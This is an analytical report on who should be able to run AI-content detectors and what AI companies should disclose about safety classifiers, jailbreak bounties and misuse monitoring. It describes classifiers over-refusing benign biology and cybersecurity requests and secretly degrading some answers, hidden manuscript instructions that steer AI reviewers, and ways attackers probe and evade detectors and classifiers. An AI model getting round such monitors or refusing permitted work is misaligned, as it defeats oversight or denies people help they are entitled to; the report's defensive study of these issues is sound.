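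Google has released more code but restricts access to its own detector. Its May 2025 announcement, *SynthID Detector*, described a portal that highlights the parts of a file most likely to carry a watermark. This highlighting is useful to journalists, but it reveals more than a verdict alone would. Google asked people to join a waiting list. Its *SynthID Detector onboarding form* limits access to working journalists and verification professionals with a corporate email address, and mentions images, audio and video but not text. The form refers everyone else to the Gemini app, whose check does not accept pasted text either, according to a guide by the editing service Vappingo.

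OpenAI announced a text watermark called textGrain on 5 October 2026. It is adding the mark to eligible ChatGPT text in the European Union, and business customers elsewhere can turn it on. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations. Approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector, which gives only a verdict. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the company plans to release the technology as open source.

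OpenAI attributes its caution to missed watermarks and false positives. In its tests, with a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. Changing a quarter of the words cut the detection rate to 17%.

Those error rates are a better reason to restrict a text detector than the fear of helping evaders. Suppose people submit 10,000 passages of 200 tokens each, and 100 of the passages carry the mark. At the rates OpenAI reports, the detector would find about 80 of the marked passages but also flag 99 unmarked ones, so more than half of its positive results would be wrong. A stricter threshold would reduce the false positives but miss more of the marked text. By contrast, a verdict-only service with a query limit seems to add fairly little risk in the experiments by Milis and colleagues.

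OpenAI already runs a public service of this kind for images and audio, and since July 2026 it has let developers build the check into their own software. Text is harder because it is easy to reword.

Meta has published the code for TextSeal, so outsiders can study how the two keys work. Milis and colleagues conclude that detection "could therefore be public", but this research finding does not commit Meta to releasing a key.

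## Who should be able to run detectors of AI text, images and video?

The case for public access is much stronger for watermark detectors, which look for a planted mark, than for passive detectors, which don't. A watermark detector that gives only a verdict adds fairly little risk, and a positive result points to a particular company's system. A passive detector often fails on unfamiliar material, and new AI models can make it less accurate even when nobody is trying to evade it.

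Journalists still need passive detectors, because much of what they check carries no mark. But it is difficult to give journalists access without also helping the people who make fakes.

### Five levels of exposure

Leibowicz and colleagues proposed a framework for this choice after holding three workshops with ten people from news organisations, technology companies, research and human rights. It therefore rests on expert judgement and not on experiments. It ranks detectors by how much their owners expose them to attackers, from least to most:

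- **Private use:** one organisation runs an unpublished detector and reveals neither its existence nor its results.
- **Controlled access:** the owner lets approved outsiders submit items, often with a limit on how many.
- **Untrained model:** the owner publishes the design but keeps the trained weights.
- **Open queries:** anyone can submit almost as many items as they like.
- **Trained model:** anyone can download the finished detector and run it.

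A detector's published design mainly helps attackers who can train their own version, such as a hostile government. The government could practise by testing its fakes against that version, which would make them more likely to pass a social network's version.

A company can also unintentionally let anyone query its detector. If a social network checks every upload and immediately labels the fakes, any user can post a video to see whether the detector catches it.

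Some attackers can invent a way to defeat a detector, others can probe it and combine existing tools, and many can only use a finished app. Leibowicz and colleagues use fictional characters to show how a method might spread from one group to the next. An academic publishes a way to defeat detectors because she believes that exposing flaws leads to better systems. A student adds the academic's code to a free video editor to make funnier videos, and a teenager then uses the editor to humiliate classmates.

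### What attackers learn from a response

An owner also gives attackers information by acting on a detector's results, unless it only counts fakes for internal statistics. Suspending a user days later, without identifying the post responsible, gives a weak signal. Publicly denouncing a particular video, or removing it after a delay, gives a strong one, and removing or labelling it immediately gives the strongest.

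Explaining how the detector identified a fake reveals still more, but people may not believe the accusation without an explanation.

A slow response would protect the detector, but it would also harm the fictional teenager's classmates. He doesn't care if the platform eventually removes his video, as long as it stays up for a few hours.

### A thousand tries

Leibowicz and colleagues estimate that someone with open queries can defeat a detector that is 99.9% accurate by testing 1,000 variations of a fake on average. If each variation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing, the average number of tries is

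1 / 0.001 = 1,000

Half of attackers would succeed within 693 tries, and about one in 20 would still be trying after 3,000.

This calculation assumes that the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is doubtful for versions of the same video. If a detector flags a video because the speaker's teeth disappear, small changes to the background may never get it past the detector.

Suppose that for one fake video in ten, 0.91% of variations pass the detector, while for the other nine, only 0.01% do. The detector still stops 99.9% of variations overall, but an attacker who sticks with one randomly chosen video now needs about 9,000 tries on average. An attacker who doesn't mind which fake gets through could cut that average to about 2,300 by giving up on each video after 300 tries and making another.

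Attackers can also learn from the answers, as Murdoch did with Photoshop's banknote detector, and this could reduce the number much further. The figure of 1,000 is therefore only a rough guide to the danger of unlimited queries.

Passive detectors may fall far short of 99.9% anyway. Facebook funded a competition in 2020 to build better deepfake detectors, and the entry that did best on videos made for the competition was about 83% accurate. On videos from real users, which nobody had made to get past the detectors, its accuracy fell to about 57% and it ranked 905th. The best entry on those videos was about 65% accurate, when guessing would have scored 50%.

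### Strong detectors for a few, weaker ones for many

Leibowicz and colleagues recommend a middle course in which a small group of trusted organisations would share the strongest detectors and use them sparingly. Civil society groups would get weaker versions through a monitored service with query limits, and would vet the journalists and activists in their networks. These groups could send an item to a stronger detector if it might do serious harm.

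The same paper considers asking academics not to publish their best detectors. People who make free video tools would then no longer have a finished detector to train against, though an intelligence agency could probably steal or rebuild one. Too much secrecy would also slow research and leave most defenders without the latest methods.

One advantage of controlled access is that a detector's owner can withdraw it. If a spy steals a reporter's password and starts testing fakes, the owner may notice the extra traffic and lock the account. The owner can't do this with software that people run on their own computers. Even with controlled access, a spy who only wants to check one finished video may make too few queries to be noticed.

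Leibowicz and Ovadya developed these ideas further with two co-authors after a workshop with about 50 organisations. *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology* (Stray, Ovadya and colleagues, 2021) added the option of detection on demand, in which a journalist sends a suspicious file to an allied group that has a detector and receives an assessment without using the detector directly.

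Any of these arrangements could leave out the people who most need help. Technology companies build most detectors, while civil society groups mainly use them. Stray and colleagues warn that access is also uneven between richer and poorer countries. A newspaper in a poor country, for example, may not know anyone who could vouch for it.

Leibowicz and colleagues accept this objection but also offer the reply that unequal access might be better than giving everyone detectors that no longer work. That reply is convincing only if the restricted detectors work well on the material that journalists in poorer countries receive.

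### Asking a specialist

WITNESS, a human rights organisation, offers detection on demand through its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force. Fact-checkers, journalists and civil society groups send the force suspicious material, and it connects them with forensic specialists who analyse the file. *TRIED*, by anlen and Wojciak, reports that the force had mixed results between March 2023 and April 2025. Both work for WITNESS, but they are frank about the force's difficulties.

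| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Audio attributed to Russia's president | A single voice and no background noise made the result more reliable |
| Audio attributed to Georgia's president | Loud music hid important clues |
| Alleged phone call between an Indian politician and an influencer | Overlapping voices hindered the analysis |
| Video purporting to show the Philippine president taking drugs | The picture quality was too poor for the tools to work |
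| Alleged radio conversation from Sudan's civil war | Inconclusive, because radio sound differed from the tools' training data |
| Speech by a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana | The specialists confirmed it was authentic, although the candidate had called it a deepfake |

These examples were selected, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. But they suggest that access was only part of the problem. The specialists already had good tools, and they still worked poorly on noisy recordings and on files that messaging apps had compressed. Making the same tools public would not have produced an answer about the Sudanese recording.

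The Ghanaian case shows why independent specialists are useful even when a video is real. Politicians can now dismiss embarrassing footage as AI-generated, and a newspaper may need someone else to contradict them. The specialists still found it hard to support their conclusion with evidence, because proving that nobody manipulated a video is harder than finding signs that somebody did.

A specialist can also explain a detector's result. Fact-checkers told anlen and Wojciak that they had trouble interpreting confidence scores. The two researchers want each tool to show which part of a file looks manipulated and which kinds of manipulation the tool can detect. Those details would also help someone practising evasion, so there is a good case for giving them to a specialist who can pass on a plain explanation.

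The drawback is that specialists have limited time, so a service like this could not check every essay at a university. Some specialists also declined cases where the file was too poor for a reliable result.

### Do passive detectors get worse after release?

Passive detectors do worse on new kinds of content, but nobody has measured how much of the decline comes from publishing the detectors. Anlen and Wojciak report that both open-source and commercial detectors performed poorly on deepfakes collected from the internet in 2024, so restricting access to the commercial models did not prevent the problem. The open-source detectors improved significantly after further training on similar deepfakes, which suggests that unsuitable training data was an important cause.

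New kinds of AI model can also cause trouble for detectors even when nobody is trying to evade them. Most language models write one token after another, while a diffusion language model starts with a passage of blanks and fills it in over several rounds. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (Tarım and Onan, 2025) compared the two using 500 research paper abstracts. One model of each kind rephrased the abstracts and wrote new ones from the papers' titles.

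They measured perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. Some detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI writing. They also measured variation in sentence length, which tends to be greater in human writing.

| Text | Perplexity | Variation in sentence length |
|---|---|---|
| Original human abstracts | 43.0 | 0.33 |
| Rephrased by the conventional model | 18.4 | 0.24 |
| Rephrased by the diffusion model | 44.6 | 0.25 |
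| Written from the title by the conventional model | 25.3 | 0.31 |
| Written from the title by the diffusion model | 17.3 | 0.18 |

A detector that relied on perplexity would probably miss the diffusion model's rephrased abstracts. Publishing the detector would not be the cause, since nobody had tried to disguise the abstracts. But the same model's new abstracts were even more predictable than the conventional model's, and its rephrased ones still had unusually even sentences. A detector that measured both perplexity and the evenness of sentences might catch them.

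Tarım and Onan infer from the two measures and a few others that existing detectors miss a lot of diffusion text, but they didn't run any detectors. They also worry that publishing better detection methods would help people evade them, and recommend testing a method against attackers before releasing its code in stages.

In a test of 19 tools that rewrite AI text to look human, many leading detectors flagged only 15% to 20% of the rewritten text. This is strong evidence that evasion works, but it reveals little about whether publishing detectors speeds it up, because a tool's maker could practise on any detector that accepts queries, even an unpublished one.

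A better test would compare a published detector with a secret one of similar quality. Suppose both catch 90% of AI text at first. A year later, both catch 70% of ordinary text from new models. On text from people trying to evade detection, the secret detector catches 55% and the published one catches 40%. New models would account for a loss of 20 percentage points, evasion that would happen without publication for 15, and publication for 15. Without the secret detector, a researcher might blame publication for the whole fall from 90% to 40%.

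### Evidence from academic publishing

Academic publishing should be a good place to look for people adapting to detectors. Conferences announce their rules on AI and check thousands of papers and reviews, and authors have strong reasons to get past the checks. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 230 publications and institutional records from this field in September 2026.

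In many controlled experiments, people or software have defeated a detector. But few studies have followed a real conference as it introduced a check, authors changed their behaviour, and the conference responded, so long-run evidence of adaptation to a particular defence is still missing.

Even measuring AI use at one moment is difficult. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, ran a detector on 969 papers submitted to it in 2026. When the detector scored whole documents, it gave 28.2% of them the maximum AI score. When it scored the same papers 100 words at a time, it flagged 12.7% with high confidence, about 150 fewer papers. A conference that changed its detector's settings between years could easily mistake the effect for a change in authors' behaviour.

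Rules that allow some AI use make detector results even harder to interpret. Researchers tested commercial detectors on 50,156 peer reviews, some written by people and some simulating people working with AI. The detectors caught most of the fully AI-written reviews, but they also labeled some reviews as fully AI-written when a person had used AI only to polish the wording, which the rules allowed.

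Some conferences now hide instructions in manuscripts that cause an AI model to include a rare phrase or citation if a reviewer asks it to write the review. In one test, the chosen citation appeared in 98.6% of AI-written reviews on average. The conference picks the phrase or citation at random, so someone who knows the method doesn't know which one to look for.

Researchers published this approach in 2025, and ICML, another machine-learning conference, still used hidden markers in 2026. Its staff checked the results by hand and punished reviewers who had broken a promise not to use AI. So the method still worked the year after publication, at least against reviewers who took no precautions. Wang and colleagues predict that some reviewers will respond by cleaning manuscripts or switching tools.

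There is also no good evidence that announcing a rule changes behaviour. According to studies in the review, AI-assisted writing grew at similar rates in journals with and without AI policies. Those studies lacked the dates when journals adopted their policies, so they could not compare behaviour before and after.

### Why governments stepped in

Companies can have commercial reasons to withhold a detector. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had built a detector that was 99.9% effective on long enough passages of ChatGPT text and had debated releasing it for two years. In a survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had reliable detection and a rival did not.

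Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem*, cite this report as a reason to impose the same rule on every company. They argue that a company should have to demonstrate a reliable detector before the public can use its AI system, and release the detector with the system. Dino Pedreschi later helped lead the group that drafted the European Union's detection rules.

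Knott and colleagues expected public detectors to start an arms race, because developers can train a new model to remove any difference that a detector finds between human and AI writing. But they thought the law could keep pressure on companies to improve their detectors, since it requires methods that reflect the current state of the technology.

A company could keep a private log of everything its model writes and compare suspicious text with it. This can catch AI text even after someone paraphrases it, but the log may contain people's private conversations.

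New rules in Europe and California require companies to let other people check for AI content, whereas a 2003 European proposal on banknote software would have made a secret detector compulsory. China and India have put more of the work of checking on online platforms.

| Place | Who must provide detection | Media | Start date | Limits on access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Providers of generative AI systems | Text, images, audio and video | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for systems already on the market | The code allows limits on text detection and encourages query limits for security |
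| California | Producers of publicly accessible generative AI systems | Images, audio and video | 2 August 2026, amended in September | Reasonable limits for security or to prevent misuse |
| China | Online platforms, for content on their services | Text, images, audio and video | 1 September 2025 | No public detector required |
| India | Large social media platforms | Images, audio and video | 20 February 2026 | No public detector required |

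### The European rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to add machine-readable marks to their systems' output and make it detectable as AI-generated. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. Companies with systems already on the market had four extra months to comply (Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33*, 2026).

The main duty in Article 50 does not specify who must be able to run a detector. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) requires companies that sign it to offer free detection to the general public wherever the public may see the content. Small providers can charge for unusually heavy use.

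A company can meet this commitment with a public specification, downloadable software or an online service. The online service protects best against repeated testing, because the company can limit queries and block suspicious accounts.

The code lets companies restrict watermark detection for ordinary running text to verified experts, including journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and regulators. It allows this because text watermarks are less reliable and could mislead people, but the restriction must end once better methods become standard. Text needs a watermark only if it is longer than 200 tokens.

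Companies must protect access to a detector if uncontrolled use could compromise the mark, and the code encourages query limits to prevent attacks. It also suggests reserving detailed results for some users, though mainly to avoid confusing the public.

Some of the protections for honest users may make attackers harder to catch. Companies must give news organisations, schools and other listed groups as many free queries as they want, so a stolen university account could be valuable. Companies must also delete submitted content immediately after checking it. They can keep traffic logs, which would reveal a sudden burst of queries, but they could not check later whether someone had submitted a thousand versions of the same picture.

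The code makes passive detectors optional because its drafters judged that the technology was not mature enough to meet the law's standards. It also allows companies to offer these detectors only to experts. This seems right given how the detectors performed for WITNESS and NeurIPS. A public tool that is often wrong could do considerable harm even if nobody used it to practise evasion.

By 2 February 2027, companies must also make it easier to find the right watermark detector. They could adopt a common way of sending queries, build a shared detector, or mark the content with a public signpost identifying the detector to use. With a signpost, a newspaper would not have to run 20 companies' detectors on one picture and risk a false positive from each. An evader could also use the signpost to learn which company's watermark to attack, so the code requires safeguards against misuse.

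### California's amended law

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires AI companies to offer a free public tool that checks whether their systems created or altered an image, video or audio recording. The act does not cover text. The tool must accept uploaded files and links, and people must be able to run it from other software.

The act originally applied only to AI systems with more than a million monthly users. An amendment that became law on 30 September 2026 removed this threshold, according to the bill record published by CalMatters (2026). A small company can now meet its duty by sending people to a suitable tool run by someone else.

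The amendment also changed when a company can restrict access to its detector. The original act allowed reasonable limits to deal with demonstrable risks to the security or integrity of the company's AI system. That wording was a poor fit for the detection dilemma, because someone who tests fakes on a detector may pose no risk to the system that generated them. The amended act also allows reasonable limits "to prevent misuse of the tool for malicious purposes".

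A company could probably use this provision to limit queries or block an account that submits hundreds of versions of one image. It would find it harder to justify a tool open only to journalists, since the law still requires public access. The company also cannot demand more personal information from users than it strictly needs to comply with the law, which makes it harder to check who they are.

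When the law came into force, state authorities could seek $5,000 for each violation, with each day counting as a separate violation, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Private individuals cannot sue under the law.

From January 2027, large online platforms in California must check the content they distribute for standard provenance records and show users what they find. They must not knowingly remove those records if keeping them is technically feasible. Makers of new cameras and recorders must offer similar records from 2028. These duties should help people who never think to visit an AI company's checking page.

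### Platform checks in China and India

China's labelling rules require AI companies to put hidden labels in the files their systems produce. Platforms must check for these labels and tell users when content is AI-generated. If a file has no hidden label but the platform finds other signs of AI, it must mark the content as suspected AI. Platforms therefore have a reason to run passive detectors as well as check for labels.

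India's rules require AI tools to label realistic synthetic images, audio and video, and to embed lasting provenance information where technically feasible. Large social media platforms must ask users to declare such content and use technical measures to check those declarations.

Neither country requires the platforms to let outsiders run their detectors, so neither needs a security exception. Millions of people benefit from a check without running it themselves, but a journalist who disagrees with a label cannot test the file independently. Attackers can still learn something about the platforms' detectors, since anyone whose video is labeled as soon as it is uploaded can try again with another version.

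## What should be published about safety classifiers and misuse monitoring?

AI companies should publish what their safety classifiers block, how often the classifiers refuse requests and how they performed in outside tests. The companies have good reason to keep private the classifiers themselves and the signals used to link abusive accounts. A company that screens its own service already checks every message. In the break-even example, publishing a detector under that condition did net harm if any attacker adapted.

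Shopkeepers can check a banknote only if they know what to look for, but an AI company's classifier can stop a request without anyone outside the company knowing how it works. Publication can still add checks at other companies, such as a small firm that builds a chatbot on a downloaded model and may have no classifier of its own.

### How a provider screens a conversation

Anthropic keeps its classifiers private but has described them in two papers. They are called Constitutional Classifiers because they are based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow and what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how Anthropic uses these rules to generate artificial examples, then trains one classifier on them to screen users' prompts and another to screen the model's answers. To change what it blocks, the company can rewrite the rules, generate new examples and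 retrain the classifiers.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), all at Anthropic, describe a newer version in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and works like this:

1. While the model writes its answer, a simple calculation called a linear probe reads the model's internal activity and gives the conversation a score.
2. If the score stays low, the answer continues.
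3. If the score is high, a separate language model reads the question together with the answer so far and gives a second score.
4. The system combines the two scores and stops the answer if the result is too high.

The formula for the last step is

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose positive scores indicate harm and the cutoff is zero. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, and the user gets the answer. Many false alarms from the probe are tolerable because each one leads only to a second check.

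In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system in the background on real traffic to one of its models. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05%. That 0.05% is an upper limit on wrongful refusals, since some of the refusals would presumably have been correct.

Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for the original classifiers in 2025. But their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of that improvement did not come from the new design. The larger gain was in efficiency, since the new system needs 3.5% of the computing power of the rebuilt one.

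### Classifiers that anyone can download

Meta, Google and OpenAI have released the weights of safety classifiers. Meta published the first Llama Guard in December 2023, and Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, classifies images as well as text. Google released ShieldGemma for text in 2024 and a version for images in 2025. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, applies a written policy supplied by the developer rather than a fixed list of banned topics, and outputs an explanation for each decision.

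| What the developer discloses | Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | gpt-oss-safeguard | Constitutional Classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned categories | Published list | Each user writes a policy | Published, in detail for cybersecurity |
| Training method | Described | Described in outline | Described in detail |
| Error rates | Results on test sets | Results on test sets | Refusal rate on real traffic, results of human attacks |
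| Weights | Released | Released | Private |
| Threshold | Each user can choose | Depends on the user's policy | Private, though the method of setting it is public |
| Who can test it | Anyone, without limit | Anyone, without limit | Customers, through their accounts |

The published error rates are hard to compare because they were measured on different kinds of messages. Meta reported a false positive rate of 4% for Llama Guard 3 on its own English test set, which would mean 40,000 wrongful refusals per million innocent messages. Anthropic's figure is 500 refusals of any kind per million real messages. Developers fill test sets with difficult cases, while most real messages are about ordinary things such as recipes and spreadsheets. A customer choosing between the two would need results on the same messages.

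Someone who downloads an open classifier has the highest level of exposure in Leibowicz and colleagues' ranking, and can practise evading it without anyone noticing. A company that uses the classifier can reduce this risk by retraining it on private examples or adding a second check. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the company can also keep its policy private and rewrite it after an attack without retraining the model. However, an attacker can guess most of a policy against bomb-making even if it is private.

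Releasing a classifier is still worthwhile for developers who have nothing better. A firm that had no classifier is better off with one that catches even a fifth of the attackers who have practised on it. The larger danger is to companies that would have built a stronger private classifier but now rely on the free one, because a single method of evading it could work against all of them.

Releasing Anthropic's weights would help other developers much less. The probe reads the internal activity of one Claude model, so it would be useless on Llama or Gemini. The second-stage classifier is a modified version of another Claude model, and Anthropic would have to release that too. Anthropic has already published the training method, which other companies can use to build probes for their own models.

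In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive argues for sharing defences because other companies can adopt safety techniques once someone publishes them (Amodei, 2026). Attackers can read the same papers, but knowing that a probe exists helps them much less than being able to run it.

### Publishing the rules

A company can also publish its list of banned categories with little added risk, because users will discover much of the list from which requests are blocked. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When one of them blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to a less capable Claude model.

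Anthropic has sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid, which the classifiers should always block.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as testing a client's network by breaking into it. Security professionals do this legitimately, but the classifiers should block it until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding software flaws that other models can already find. The classifiers allow many of these requests and block a large fraction.
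- **Benign use**, such as installing patches or studying for a certificate, which the classifiers should allow.

The third group contains much of what Anthropic calls its safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers deliberately block some that are probably harmless. Small mistakes are then less dangerous, because a request that slips past may still be harmless.

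A hospital's IT department can see from the published list that patching should be allowed and that a block is probably a mistake. An attacker learns that ransomware is forbidden, which he could have guessed. He would get more help from knowing the exact boundary inside the low-risk group, but the list does not include it.

The safety margin also affects many people. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the safeguards activate in less than 5% of sessions on average. That rate isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% in the weapons trial, because a session may contain many messages and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects. If the true figure were 4%, 40,000 of every million sessions would have at least one message diverted.

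Biologists were affected most, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August, with advice from internal and external experts, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe innocent uses in more detail. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related diversions by about 85% in testing.

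This helped patients asking about lab results, but the 85% does not measure the new classifier's accuracy. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research questions, but does not say how often it misses them. Publishing that rate would let outsiders judge whether the company had removed false positives or simply made the classifier more lenient. Attackers would learn that some attempts succeed, but not which ones.

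Companies can also limit an answer without refusing it. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 degrades its answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts the cybersecurity and biology filters, which notify users when they trigger. But it criticises the safeguards on AI development, which Anthropic described in the model's long technical report.

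A covert feature on a banknote doesn't harm honest people, who can spend the note without knowing about it, but a secretly weakened answer can waste a week of an honest engineer's time. If a company weakens answers to keep attackers from learning whether they were flagged, it should at least announce prominently which subjects are affected, so that other users know when to get a second opinion.

### Paying people to attack the classifier

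Public testing gives outsiders some evidence about a classifier they cannot download. In February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It was looking especially for a universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting that defeats the safeguards on most questions in a subject. Over about a week, 339 people had more than 300,000 conversations with the model. Four got it to answer all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

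Testing for the newer system also used eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a weakness as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. These were the results for successive versions:

| Version | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Weaknesses per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
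| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final system with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

Testers have found at least one serious weakness in every version of Anthropic's classifiers, but such weaknesses have become rarer. The old system checked answers without the questions, and Anthropic fixed this by using one classifier to check both together. Anthropic published the old system's weaknesses and the fix in the same paper.

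The evidence for the final version is weaker than the table suggests. If that version were no better than the previous generation, testers would have found 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The testers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, and a well-funded group could spend far more.

A bounty programme can also miss jailbreaks that other people find. Testers of the two-stage system found no universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A finding of no universal jailbreak therefore depends on who looked and how much time they had.

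Fable 5 went through a similar test before its launch. SC Media reports that about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours of work produced two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks, but no universal one. Anthropic also ran automated attacks that could back up and try again when blocked. These succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against an earlier Claude model. Most of the tasks were simple, so neither rate is a good estimate of the risk of a real cyberattack.

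### When to publish a weakness

Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government barred foreigners from using it. Officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got the model to identify software flaws that its classifiers should have kept it from finding. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly, so it suspended the model for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says weaker models could find the same flaws and that the reported technique reached only into the safety margin. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

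The 99% figure applies to one technique that Anthropic had already studied, and is little evidence of how well the classifier will handle the next one. The new classifier also flags more innocent requests during ordinary programming. A company that announced only the 99% figure would give a misleading picture of the change.

Anthropic now invites researchers to report weaknesses privately, and has drafted a scale for rating them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and has four components:

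- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available;
- how many different tasks it works on;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily an attacker can find out about it.

A technique gets the full score on the last component if it is already public, and zero if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted researcher has kept it confidential. Two equally powerful jailbreaks can therefore receive different ratings because someone has posted one of them online.

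This supports keeping a weakness private until the company has repaired it. The delay can be short because the company changes the classifier on its own computers, without waiting for customers to install anything. Publishing the weakness afterwards helps other developers look for it in their own systems. It may also help attackers if those developers are slow, so Anthropic's plan to share new safeguards with government testers first seems sensible.

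Permanent secrecy about safeguard failures is harder to justify than temporary secrecy. When OpenAI offered $25,000 in 2025 for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards, participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Such an agreement protects users while the company works on a fix, but it also lets the company decide whether to ever disclose a failure. A company could keep the prompts confidential and still publish how many people took part, how many hours they spent and how many succeeded.

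### What companies reveal about banned accounts

To monitor misuse, Anthropic uses more powerful classifiers than its live ones to search past conversations for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. Companies sometimes publish reports about the accounts they ban.

OpenAI's reports describe scams, hacking and covert political campaigns. By October 2025, the company had reported disrupting more than 40 networks since February 2024. In January 2025, Google described how government-backed hackers used its Gemini model, mostly for routine work such as research and programming. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites another Anthropic threat report, from September 2026.

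AI companies' misuse reports usually cover who the users appeared to be, what they wanted and how much the AI helped. They may include web addresses or traces of malicious software that other companies can search for. The companies generally withhold the signals that linked accounts and the amount of suspicious activity that triggers a review.

It is reasonable to publish descriptions of scams but withhold how they were detected. A bank can use a description of a new scam to warn its customers without knowing how OpenAI linked the scammers' accounts. The scammers already know what they asked for, but they may not know whether a payment card, their working hours or the wording of their prompts gave them away.

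People who have not been caught can also learn from the reports. A hacker can read that a company noticed someone doing similar work and move to another service. But the best-documented changes in behaviour are not clearly responses to a report. OpenAI found in 2025 that one network had asked ChatGPT to remove em dashes from its writing, apparently because people online had begun to treat them as a sign of AI. OpenAI could not have kept that public discussion secret.

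OpenAI also found a Russian influence operation called Stop News using its models again after earlier bans. The operators knew about the bans, so their return doesn't show what they learned from the published report. A company could test whether operators learn from its reports by comparing groups it named in a report with similar groups it banned quietly at about the same time. If the named groups changed their methods more, they probably learned something from the report.

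### How bans make practice expensive

A failed attempt on a company's own service can get an attacker's account banned. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and each failure carries a 2% chance of a ban. The attacker still needs 1,000 attempts on average, but he will lose about 20 accounts over the 999 failures. He has to replace them using new phone numbers and payment cards, and any detail he reuses may help the company ban the next account sooner.

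Delaying a ban reveals less about what triggered it and gives the company time to find related accounts. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them.

But a delay is dangerous if the first successful answer could do serious harm. A company can refuse requests about nerve agents immediately and still wait before banning the account, so that the user doesn't learn about the investigation.

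Bans do little against people who steal accounts or switch to a model they can run themselves. They also affect innocent users, especially security researchers and novelists whose questions resemble those of criminals. If each refusal carried a 2% chance of a ban, someone wrongly refused 35 times would have about an even chance of losing their account. A company should therefore consider more than the number of refusals before banning anyone, and tell people how to appeal.

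Anthropic publishes totals for banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals. Such figures don't help people avoid a ban. They would be more informative if companies also reviewed a sample of banned accounts that had not appealed, because many wrongly banned people probably just sign up with a competitor.

### Letting outsiders check

Even when a company publishes figures, it is still assessing its own work. Amodei conceded this about Anthropic's long reports on its models in September 2026, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) interprets the remark as an admission that a long report can be incomplete.

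After a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the examples had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. These claims may be correct, but the public cannot inspect the usage records, and publishing them would expose other customers' conversations.

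Auditors can solve much of this problem without a public release. By November 2026, Anthropic had given the evaluators METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. An auditor with such access could measure how often the classifiers miss a dangerous request, read a sample of wrongly refused requests, and publish the totals but not the prompts.

This arrangement works only while the company allows it. Government testers had worked with early versions of Anthropic's safeguards and with data from its classifiers, and their findings led to changes. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that without pre-launch access, the British institute misses the period when the company can still change the safeguards. Testers can still find problems after launch, but attackers can look for them then too.

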